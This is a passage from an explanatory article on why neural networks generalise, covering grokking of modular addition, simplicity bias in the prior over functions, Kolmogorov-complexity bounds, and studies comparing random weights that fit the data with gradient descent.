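Another measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest complete description. Three permutations and the instruction to add fully describe a renamed addition table, and they take about 1,500 bits for p = 97. Nearly all Latin squares of that size need more than 34,000 bits because there are so many of them. By this measure, renamed addition is much simpler than the controls.

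But a short description is not enough either. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, trained networks on half of the table for several polynomials modulo 97. The networks fitted the training cells in every case, with these results in the held-out cells:

| Rule (modulo 97) | Held-out accuracy | Rule with one term added | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | (4a + b²)³ + ab | 2.27% |
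| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² | 3.93% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b | 72.32% |

Every rule in this table has a far shorter description than a typical renamed addition table, yet the networks learned renamed addition and failed on the rules with an added term.

Doshi and colleagues suggest a different dividing line, conjecturing that networks reach 100% accuracy on rules of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), where g₁, g₂ and h are any functions on the numbers modulo p. A network can compute such a rule by placing a at the position of g₁(a) on the circle and b at the position of g₂(b), adding the angles as usual, and applying h to the result. Renamed addition has this form, with g₁, g₂ and h all permutations. So does multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime, where g₁ and g₂ are logarithms.

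The conjecture is unproven and leaves some results unexplained, such as why accuracy in the last row of the table falls only to 72% when the same rule modulo 23 gave 2.64%. Gu and colleagues tried nine polynomial rules in a further 81 runs and saw a similar split. Networks generalised in every run on six of the rules and in none on the other three, which have cross terms (a and b multiplied together).

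A network may be able to compute a rule that it fails to learn. Doshi and colleagues built a network by hand from parts that multiply and parts that add. It computed rules such as 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ modulo 97 without error, though they report that standard networks do not learn these rules from examples. The hand-built network has more layers than the ones they trained, so the comparison is not exact.

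Networks can also learn patterns other than addition on a circle. Gu and colleagues trained networks on 64-symbol tables from group theory, the branch of algebra that studies operations of this kind. In one table, the operation adds two six-bit strings bit by bit, modulo 2, and all six runs reached 100% held-out accuracy. In another, the operation combines rotations and reflections of a regular 32-sided polygon, where the order of the two inputs matters, and the median accuracy was 87%.

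Networks can still generalise when the table is slightly irregular, but Gu and colleagues found that generalisation broke down once they had changed around 2 to 5% of the answers in a cyclic addition table.

### How much of the table is needed?

Gu and colleagues also looked for the smallest training fraction that reliably leads to the sum. They raised the fraction in steps of one percentage point until all five of their runs got every held-out cell right:

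| Modulus p | Training fraction needed | Number of training cells |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.33 | 728 |
| 79 | 0.25 | 1,560 |
| 113 | 0.23 | 2,936 |
| 211 | 0.20 | 8,904 |

The fraction falls as the table grows, but the number of cells rises. Four moduli are too few to establish a formula for the trend.

These thresholds also depend on the network and the training method. At p = 113, Gu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer for 80,000 steps of gradient descent with momentum, and all five runs succeeded with 23% of the table. Opus and Lu trained a transformer and stopped after 40,000 passes, and all 16 runs failed with 25% of the table.

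For p = 113, 114 cells are enough for a learner that considers only functions of the form αa + βb + γ. The networks needed about 26 times as many. Their inductive bias favours addition strongly enough for them to learn it despite an enormous number of alternatives, but it is much weaker than knowing in advance that the rule is linear.

What the network learns also depends on which cells are missing. The results above are for training cells chosen at random from the whole table. In experiments from 2025 that Gu and colleagues reproduce, researchers trained on 30% of the table for p = 97 but took no training cells from one region. When they excluded the square in which both inputs are at most 30, the final accuracy was still 99%. When they raised the limit to 60, it dropped to 57%. When they excluded every cell whose first input was at most 67, it was under 8%. In that last case, most numbers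 never appeared as the first input in training, so the examples gave the network little information about how to treat them there.

### Sums of many numbers

Adding more than two numbers modulo p is much harder. The table for a sum of N numbers has p^N cells. For 16 numbers modulo 257, that is about 4 × 10³⁸ cells, and a training set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Changing any one number also changes the answer, so a network that handles only some of the numbers correctly does no better than guessing.

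*Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) reports that, until recently, networks could do modular addition with at most six numbers. The task is relevant to cryptography because some encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of a problem that involves long modular sums. With 16 numbers modulo 257, networks trained in the ordinary way gave answers that were correct or off by one only 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for random guessing.

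They raised this to 99.8% by adding training examples in which many of the 16 numbers are zero, and by adding a term to the loss that keeps the network's output away from the centre of the circle. With these methods, between 93% and 96% of the answers to sums of 128 numbers were off by at most 0.5% of the modulus. For their largest modulus, 974,269, that is an error of up to 4,871.

The first step of the Fourier circuit was also already built into their network, which received each number as a point on a circle and gave its answer as another such point. Networks that receive bare symbols have to learn to map them onto a circle.

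Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, improved on this. Addition without a modulus is easy for networks, and the difficulty comes from the wrapping round. In some of the training examples, they therefore replaced the target by the sum modulo a multiple of the original modulus, so that it wraps round less often. They compared the share of exactly right answers with what the earlier method achieved in their own runs, using a million training examples:

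| Form of the input | Numbers added | Modulus | Saxena and colleagues' method | Kikuchi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare symbols | 16 | 97 | 1.1% | 81.9% |
| Bare symbols | 32 | 257 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| Points on a circle | 16 | 97 | 92.6% | 99.9% |
| Points on a circle | 64 | 433 | 11.4% | 53.8% |

In 2026, small networks trained from scratch can add dozens of numbers if the designer chooses examples, targets and inputs that help them. Without such help, gradient descent doesn't find the sum, even though the rule is still obvious to a person looking at the data. So the bias that helps networks learn to add two numbers is not a general preference for the right rule.

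### Answers that are partly right

Networks can also learn one part of an answer and not the rest. People add multi-digit numbers starting with the units, because they need to know what to carry. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes transformers that learned the digits in the opposite order, starting with the most significant. On multiplication of a long number by a single digit, the transformers also learned the units early, and learned the remaining digits from most to least significant.

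Gu and colleagues found something similar in tables that combine a regular part with a random one, where networks learned only the regular part. Each of 64 symbols stood for a bit and a number from 0 to 31. The bits add modulo 2, while the numbers combine according to a random Latin square. After training on 30% of a table's cells, the networks got the bit right in 98% of the held-out cells but the whole answer right in only 0.3% (both medians).

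With more training data, networks can also get the rest of the answer right if the random part is small enough. In another set of tables, each symbol stood for three bits and a number from 0 to 7, and only the numbers followed a random Latin square. With 20% of the table in training, the networks got the first bit right in 95% of the held-out cells and the whole answer right in 1.7%. With 30% in training, they got the whole answer right in 88% of the held-out cells, and with 40%, in 98.5%.

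Separate runs don't always learn the same part. In tables whose symbols contain two bits and a number from 0 to 15, one network was right about the first bit in 46% of the held-out cells, no better than chance, but was right 99% of the time about another yes-or-no property built from the two bits.

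## Why do far more weight settings produce some functions than others?

A network computes some function even before training. If an experimenter draws its starting weights at random, each function f has a certain probability of coming up. This probability is P(f), the prior over functions. In symbols,

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(w) = f] p(w) dw

where N(w) is the function that the weights w produce, p(w) is the distribution of the starting weights, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two functions agree on every input and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the volume of weight space that belongs to f.

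A network with two weights is small enough to work out by hand. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose both weights come independently from a bell curve centred on zero:

| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 |
| Only w₁ positive, and larger in size | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/8 |
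| Only w₁ positive, and smaller in size | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/8 |
| Only w₂ positive, and larger in size | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/8 |
| Only w₂ positive, and smaller in size | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1/8 |

Ten of the sixteen possible functions never occur, and the other six are not equally likely. The number of 1s among the outputs can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. In their *Supplementary Information*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe a theorem that extends this pattern to single-layer networks with any number of input bits. With seven bits, the number of 1s ranges from 0 to 127, each with probability 1/128. The function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128, while the many functions with 64 ones share a total probability of 1/128.

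Deeper networks can compute many more functions, but the prior remains very uneven. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. They drew its weights up to ten billion times and ranked the functions by how often they came up. The function at rank k had probability of about 1/(88.7k), so the most common one came up in roughly 1% of draws. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰.

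### Short descriptions and spare weights

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain the unevenness with a simpler machine that reads a string of bits describing a function and ignores everything after an "END" marker. Suppose every string has 100 bits and all strings are equally likely. If a function has a 10-bit description, including the marker, the remaining 90 bits can be anything, so at least 2⁹⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings produce it. A function whose shortest description takes 90 bits leaves only 10 bits free. The first function is therefore about 2⁸⁰ times as likely as the second.

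Unused neurons in a neural network are like the ignored bits. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A function that needs few neurons therefore leaves many weights free.

Random choice favours simple functions here only because short descriptions leave spare bits after their markers. If one instead picks uniformly among the valid descriptions, each cut off at its marker, there are no spare bits and short descriptions lose their advantage.

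Kolmogorov complexity makes "short description" precise. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print x and stop. A string of 64 repetitions of "01" has a short program, but a typical string of 128 coin tosses doesn't. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings and fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs under 118 bits long, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

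In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff asked how likely such a computer is to print x if coin tosses supply its program. He used a machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, so each program determines where it stops, as with the END marker. A program of length l then has probability 2^(−l), and the probability of x is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that print it. The shortest one contributes 2^(−K(x)). Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the total exceeds this by at most a constant factor, so up to that factor, strings with shorter descriptions are more probable on this machine.

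Solomonoff induction uses these probabilities to predict how a string continues. It keeps every program that has printed the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no general method can determine which programs eventually stop. Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity to neural networks, which can also represent nearly every function and strongly favour simple ones. But the mathematical guarantee for networks is weaker.

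### What the simplicity bound proves

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied an earlier result about input–output maps to neural networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and on the substitute, but not on f.

Such a bound comes from a coding argument. Suppose random weights produce a function f with probability P(f). As in Morse code, we can give common functions short codewords and rare functions long ones, using about −log₂ P(f) bits for f. Anyone who knows the network and the distribution of its weights can reconstruct this code, so a description of the network plus the codeword fully describes f. The length of the shortest description of f, K(f), therefore satisfies K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c, where c is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the network. For example, a function that comes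 up once in a thousand draws needs only about ten bits beyond the description of the network. Rearranging the inequality gives the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

The argument shows that a complex function can't be probable if the network has a short description, but it doesn't show that simple functions are probable. Even a prior that gives every function the same probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ satisfies the bound. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that the map from weights to functions is biased, only what form a bias would take. The bound is also weak for small problems, because a function on seven bits never needs much more than 128 bits to describe, and describing the network could easily take as many.

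The evidence that networks are biased comes from sampling weight settings and measuring the complexity of the functions they produce. The main measure, based on Lempel–Ziv compression, is the number of new patterns added to a dictionary while reading through the function's 128 outputs in order. In 10⁸ draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Other measures gave similar results, including the length of a simplified logical formula for the function and the share of inputs where flipping one bit changes the output.

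These measures can differ from Kolmogorov complexity. The digits of π, for instance, have high Lempel–Ziv complexity, though a short program prints them.

Some simple functions are also rare. Mingard and colleagues give the example of a rule on five bits that outputs 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal. Its string of outputs is 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 10⁸ draws. Networks trained on 16 of the 32 inputs did not generalise very well on this rule, and they did worse than chance on parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s is even or odd. With seven bits and 100 of the 128 inputs in training, the networks learned both rules well.

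### How strong does the bias have to be?

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner that favours simple functions only a little will still usually pick a complex one. Mingard and colleagues argue that ordinary networks have a prior close to 2^(−K), which exactly cancels this growth. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. All the functions of complexity K together then have a weight of 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K):

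| K | Number of functions | Total weight, α = 1 | Total weight, α = 0.9 | Total weight, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁶ | 1 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 60 | 10¹⁸ | 1 | 64 | 10⁹ |
| 120 | 10³⁶ | 1 | 4,096 | 10¹⁸ |

With α = 1, a random draw is as likely to have a complexity of 20 as of 120. With α = 0.9, it is about a thousand times more likely to have a complexity of 120 than of 20. Each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one, but the complex functions greatly outnumber the simple ones.

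Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias matters for learning by changing the prior. They used networks with ten layers of 40 neurons and tanh activations, which keep each neuron's output between −1 and 1. The strength of the bias in these networks depends on σ, the typical size of the random starting weights (scaled for layer width). When σ is well above 1, deep tanh networks are chaotic, meaning that a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. In the limit of infinite depth and very large weights, the prior becomes uniform.

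They trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs until all 64 answers were right, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target function. The uniform learner performed at chance on every target. The σ = 1 networks did much better than the σ = 8 networks on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The σ = 1 networks typically learned functions simpler than the target, and the σ = 8 networks learned more complex ones.

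In another experiment, they trained on 100 inputs and discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. This left 28 held-out inputs, few enough to check all 2²⁸ functions consistent with the training data for the uniform learner. Its error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and rose steadily as they raised the limit. The error of the σ = 1 networks hardly changed, because these networks almost never produced functions above the target's complexity.

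Even the σ = 8 networks, the most chaotic, were strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that these networks produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. They had to extrapolate, because 10⁸ draws are too few to observe such rare events. There are 2¹²⁸ functions in total, and 10²⁵ is only about 2⁸³, so a particular one of the simplest functions would still come up about once in 3 × 10¹³ draws.

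Training examples can make up for a weak bias, but the weaker the bias, the more examples it takes. As a rough calculation, suppose the target has complexity 20 and there are 64 examples. Nearly all of the 2⁶⁴ consistent functions have a complexity close to 128, so their combined weight is about 2^(64 − 128α), compared with 2^(−20α) for the target. The target outweighs them by a factor of 2⁴⁴ when α = 1, but they outweigh the target by a factor of about 1,000 when α = 0.5.

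The two sides balance when the number of examples is 20α + 128(1 − α). In general, the examples have to supply about αK + (1 − α)N bits, where K is the complexity of the target and N is the number of bits in the whole table of answers. Only the second term grows with the table. Weakening the bias from α = 1 to α = 0.9 raises the number of examples needed for the seven-bit target above by about 11. For modular addition with p = 113, the whole table contains about 87,000 bits, so the same weakening would add about 8,700 bits, a tenth of the table, however simple the target is.

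A referee called the experiment's seven-bit setting "extremely unrealistic" in the journal's *Peer Review File*. Mingard and colleagues replied that the network can represent all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily overfit, which is the behaviour that needs explaining. They also found that larger starting weights led to worse generalisation on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), but they could not calculate the effect of the prior directly for these sets.

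A more serious difficulty is that σ, which sets the size of the starting weights, affects more than the prior. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, have nearly the same prior whatever σ is. When Mingard and colleagues trained such networks with cross-entropy loss, σ made little difference to generalisation, as their account predicts. With squared-error loss, larger starting weights made generalisation worse even though the prior was nearly the same, so the prior is not the only thing that determines what a network learns. Mingard and colleagues attribute the worse generalisation to smaller margins, where the margin is how far the network's score is from the point at which its answer would change.

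### How many hypotheses are really in play?

The prior can also replace the raw count of functions in an estimate of how much data a learner needs. A guess-and-check learner draws random weights until the network fits every training example. If a single draw fits the training set S with probability P(S), the learner needs 1/P(S) draws on average. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions f that fit S.

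1. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. If the learner tries M functions, the probability that any function this bad fits all the examples is at most M × e^(−εm).
3. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have m ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.
4. Since M is about 1/P(S), the number of examples needed grows with −ln P(S).

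So the learner behaves as if it were choosing from about 1/P(S) hypotheses, however many functions the network can represent. The argument is not yet a proof, because the number of draws depends on the training set. Buzaglo and colleagues close this gap by using the probability P(f*) that a random network computes the target f* on all inputs. Such a network fits every possible training set, so P(S) is at least P(f*). They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε if the number of examples exceeds

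(−ln P(f*) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

For example, a yes-or-no rule on strings of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Suppose one random network in a million computes the right rule, and we want an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The formula gives (13.8 + 11.1)/0.1, or about 249 examples. If only one network in a trillion computes the rule, the number rises to 387. If all rules were equally likely, the formula would give more than seven million examples, about seven times the number of possible inputs.

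For the uniform learner on yes-or-no rules, P(S) is 2^(−m), because each new example halves the share of functions that fit. The effective number of hypotheses therefore grows as fast as the data can eliminate them. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related bound, which limits the expected error to about 1 − P(S)^(1/m) when m is large. For the uniform learner, the bound is 1/2, the error rate of random guessing. With a simplicity bias and a simple target, P(S) eventually stops falling, because most of the random networks that still fit compute the target or something close to it.

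A network can learn even when the effective number of hypotheses is enormous. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied their bound to a network trained on 10,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They estimated P(S) by treating the network as infinitely wide and obtained an error bound of 13.4%, while the actual error was 2.3%. This bound implies a P(S) of around 10⁻⁶²⁰, or 10⁶²⁰ effective hypotheses, but coin tosses would match all 10,000 labels with a probability of only 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. When the researchers replaced some of the labels with random ones, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude and the error rose.

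### Wide networks and narrow teachers

Using the formula of Buzaglo and colleagues requires knowing that P(f*) is not too small. They show this for targets that a narrow "teacher" network can compute, even if the learner's network is much wider. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 10 hidden neurons and the learner has 1,000. The learner computes the teacher's function if 10 of its neurons copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the other 990 are zero. This fixes 1,000 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones. The other 99,000 weights can have any value, so P(f*) is at least Q^(−2,000). With Q = 4, the formula requires about 28,000 examples for an error below 10%. A bound that counts every setting of all 101,000 weights would require about 1.4 million.

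In this example, the 990 unused neurons add only one constraint each. In deeper networks they add more, because each neuron that copies the teacher needs a zero weight on its connection from every unused neuron in the layer before it. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the number of constraints falls sharply if each neuron has an extra weight that multiplies its whole input, because setting that one weight to zero switches the neuron off.

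The theorem applies to networks with yes-or-no outputs, and it assumes that a narrow teacher exists. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the bound would account for an error of 25% on the ImageNet collection of photographs if a teacher with about 159,000 weights could do the task. Buzaglo and colleagues could not check whether such a teacher exists.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) build on this reasoning to clarify a popular explanation of why networks generalise, which is that networks that generalise well take up most of the volume among those that fit the data. They object that this is either circular or poorly defined, because whether a function generalises depends on the target and the new inputs, which the training set alone doesn't determine. The prior over functions, by contrast, is a property of the network and the distribution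 of its weights. In their view, good solutions take up a large volume because of simplicity bias when the target is simple. Their experiments address a separate question, which is how random weights compare with gradient descent.

### Does the prior explain generalisation?

The derivation of the formula uses the target function's probability under the network's prior, not its simplicity. A network whose prior favoured a small set of very complicated functions would learn those quickly and fail on simple ones. Simplicity bias explains why the probability is high for some targets, but it can't make learning easy for all of them.

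Valle Pérez and colleagues confirmed that the bias does not help with complex targets. On truly random functions, their networks did no better than the uniform learner, and sometimes did worse. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that worse performance on complex targets must offset the gains on simple ones.

The success of networks on practical tasks therefore also depends on the data being simple in the right way. Some evidence suggests that it is. Spigler and colleagues estimated that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 numbers each, vary in about 35. One proposed explanation is that the laws of physics are mathematically simple. But this is a claim about the world, and no fact about a network's prior can establish it. In modular addition, the data is simple because the experimenter chose a simple rule.

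Simplicity also depends on the language used for description. A universal computer can have any particular string built in, which makes that string simple to describe on that computer. Switching to another universal computer changes all complexities by at most a fixed amount, but this amount can be large compared with the complexity of a small function. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has argued for this reason, among others, that Solomonoff's theory does not justify a preference for simple hypotheses. Predicting what a network will learn requires a language that matches the network, and a person's idea of a short formula may not match it.

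### The prior for modular addition

The measurements of P(f) above cover yes-or-no functions and image labels, not modular addition. A symmetry argument shows that measuring P(f) for modular addition by direct sampling would be hopeless.

Before training, the weights for every symbol come from the same distribution, so renaming the symbols in an addition table doesn't change its probability P(f). For p = 113 there are (113!)³ possible renamings. Some give the same table, which leaves about 10⁵⁴⁷ different ones. These tables are equally probable and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the original addition table has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁷. This limit assumes that the network has separate weights for the first and second inputs. If the inputs share weights, only renamings that change both inputs in the same way count, and the limit is about 10⁻³⁶⁴.

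A probability of 10⁻⁵⁴⁷ corresponds to about 1,800 bits, far more than it takes to write down "add a and b and take the remainder". So the sum is another function with a short formula and a low prior probability. The network can't use the short formula without information about which number each symbol stands for, and that information accounts for the 1,800 bits. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that networks also learn addition tables with shuffled names.

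The same symmetry sets a minimum size for the training set. The answers in n cells can form at most 113^n combinations, so it takes at least about 267 cells to single out one of 10⁵⁴⁷ equally likely tables. A learner that knows the rule has the form αa + βb + γ needs only three well-chosen cells, such as (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Not knowing the names therefore raises the minimum from three cells to at least about 267, but the networks of Gu and colleagues needed 2,936.

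The sum can have a tiny prior probability and still be the most probable function that fits. With a training fraction of 30%, a network that guessed each cell independently would fit all 3,830 training cells with probability about 10⁻⁷⁸⁶³. If other functions fitted only by such luck, the sum would be more probable than all of them combined as long as its own prior probability was well above that figure. But a random network's answers in different cells are not independent, so the combined probability of the other functions that fit could be higher than this estimate. Pakman and colleagues mention that Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied grokking with a method for estimating volumes in weight space. Such a method groups networks by their training loss and their performance on new inputs, so researchers can compare good and bad solutions without waiting for a randomly drawn network to compute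 the sum.

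## Would random weights that fit the data do as well as gradient descent?

The prior over functions describes networks with random weights, not trained ones. Guess-and-check compares the two by drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. It uses the same architecture and data as ordinary training but never improves a network step by step. If the networks it finds did as well on held-out inputs as trained ones, the architecture would mostly determine which of the fitting functions is chosen, and gradient descent would mainly be a faster way to find a fit.

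According to the volume hypothesis, random weights that fit the training data would do roughly as well as weights found by gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues define it as the claim that networks with low error on new inputs take up a large volume among the weight settings with zero training error. Its supporters add that gradient descent finds these networks because they make up most of that volume.

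Guess-and-check ends with a consistent function f with probability P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the prior probability of f and P(S) is the combined prior probability of all consistent functions. This is the Bayesian posterior probability of f. Gradient descent has its own probability of ending with f, which we can estimate by training many networks from different random starts.

These two probabilities can differ even in a network with two weights. Take again the network that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, with both weights drawn from the same bell curve. Suppose the only training example is that the input 10 gives 1. A network fits this example if w₁ is positive, which leaves three functions. Gradient descent changes only w₁, because x₂ is 0 in the example, and always increases it. With very small steps, the probabilities are:

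| Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Guess-and-check | Gradient descent, stopped at the first fit | Gradient descent, continued indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

If training stops at the first fit, every run that began with a negative w₁ ends with w₁ barely above zero, which makes the last function more common. If training continues, the loss keeps falling as w₁ grows. Eventually w₁ outweighs any negative w₂, and no run ends with the last function. So what gradient descent finds depends on how long training continues as well as on the volumes.

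### Guess-and-check against SGD

The first large comparison supported the volume hypothesis. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle Pérez and two colleagues trained standard networks to zero training error many times and recorded how often each function came up. These frequencies correlated well with the posterior probabilities, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of what SGD found. The team concluded that SGD is not the primary source of inductive bias, though it has smaller effects of its own.

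Pakman and colleagues object that the argument relies on treating the networks as infinitely wide, which real networks are not. Correlation is also a weak test here, because two sets of probabilities that span many orders of magnitude can correlate well and still differ by large factors, which could change the typical accuracy.

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues named the volume hypothesis and tested it by running guess-and-check. They reported that the networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained by SGD when the two had similar losses. They calculated these losses after dividing each network's scores by a measure of the size of its weights.

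Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this match to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They gave each method 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, scaled to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check hardly changed.

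The reason is that the two methods use a network's scores differently. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number multiplies the final scores by the same number. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers don't change. Guess-and-check accepts or rejects a network based only on its answers, so the scale of the weights doesn't matter.

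SGD follows the loss, which does depend on the scale of the weights. In a network with five layers, drawing weights between −1 and 1 instead of −0.2 and 0.2 makes the scores 5⁵ = 3,125 times larger. A lead of 0.01 for the right answer becomes a lead of about 31. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to this lead m has size 1/(1 + e^m), so it falls from about 0.5 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. SGD then practically stops once it classifies the training images correctly, even if the margin on some of them is small relative to the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared guess-and-check with SGD runs that stopped too early.

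Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training almost always improved their accuracy on new images. The networks that SGD reaches must therefore take up only a small part of the volume that fits the data, at least with so few examples.

Guess-and-check is too slow for larger training sets. A learner that tosses a coin for each image fits 32 two-class images about once in 4 billion attempts. Peleg and Hein therefore used at most 32 images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Within these limits, they tested three types of network at several widths and depths:

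- Wider networks generalised better when SGD trained them, but guess-and-check did about equally well at every width. The probability that a random network fitted the data hardly changed either. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which finds larger margins in wider networks.
- Deeper networks did worse under guess-and-check, and either worse or no better under SGD. Since both methods showed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

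Chiang and colleagues concluded that width also helps guess-and-check. Peleg and Hein show that this depends on how one normalises the loss. The conclusion reverses if one divides the scores by an estimate of how sharply they respond to the input instead of by the size of the weights.

Theory supports part of this picture. In *Do neural networks need gradient descent to generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider but better as more are multiplied together. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed on images, so the effect of depth probably depends on the task.

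### Measuring volumes without lucky draws

Physicists can measure volumes too small to find by random sampling. They call the number of settings with a given property the density of states. Suppose a million weight settings give a held-out accuracy of 30% and only one gives 90%. Random draws would find the second kind about once in a million attempts. But a random walk that rejects the right fraction of moves from the second group into the first spends equal time in both, and the ratio of their sizes can be calculated from that fraction.

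Pakman and colleagues used a method of this kind, the Wang–Landau algorithm, on image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1. In outline:

1. Start with the same estimated volume g for every combination of training and held-out accuracy, and with a factor f = e, or about 2.718.
2. Flip the signs of a few random weights and compute both accuracies of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
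4. Multiply g for the current combination by f, which makes the walk less likely to return to it.
5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue. Stop when f is below about 1.00001.

At the end, g is proportional to the true volume. Among the networks that fit every training image, g has a sharp peak at one held-out accuracy, and guess-and-check would almost certainly land near it. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, and the longest calculation took 645 hours. The results for this network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, were:

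| Training images | MNIST, random weights that fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random weights that fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Random networks were far more accurate than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the architecture itself has a useful bias. Gradient descent did even better in every case. Its lead on MNIST shrank from 30 percentage points to 13.5 as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

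This conclusion depends on how one measures gradient descent's lead. On MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, but 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. For the other two architectures in the study, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. Because 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set, the results don't show whether the two methods ever become equally accurate.

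Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, had reported the opposite using a related method. Typical networks with a low training loss did as well as networks trained by SGD or better, especially when the networks were narrow. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data, since Peleg and Hein used little and Yang and colleagues used much more.

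The two studies also count different networks, which may explain part of their disagreement. Yang and colleagues counted networks with a low training loss, which requires scoring the right answers clearly above the wrong ones, while Pakman and colleagues counted every network that classified the training images correctly, even by a tiny margin.

Restricting weights to +1 and −1 also gives every setting the same sum of squares, so the measured volumes can't reflect differences between large and small weights, which matter in modular addition. Gradient descent doesn't work directly on such weights, so Pakman and colleagues trained real-valued copies and used only their signs.

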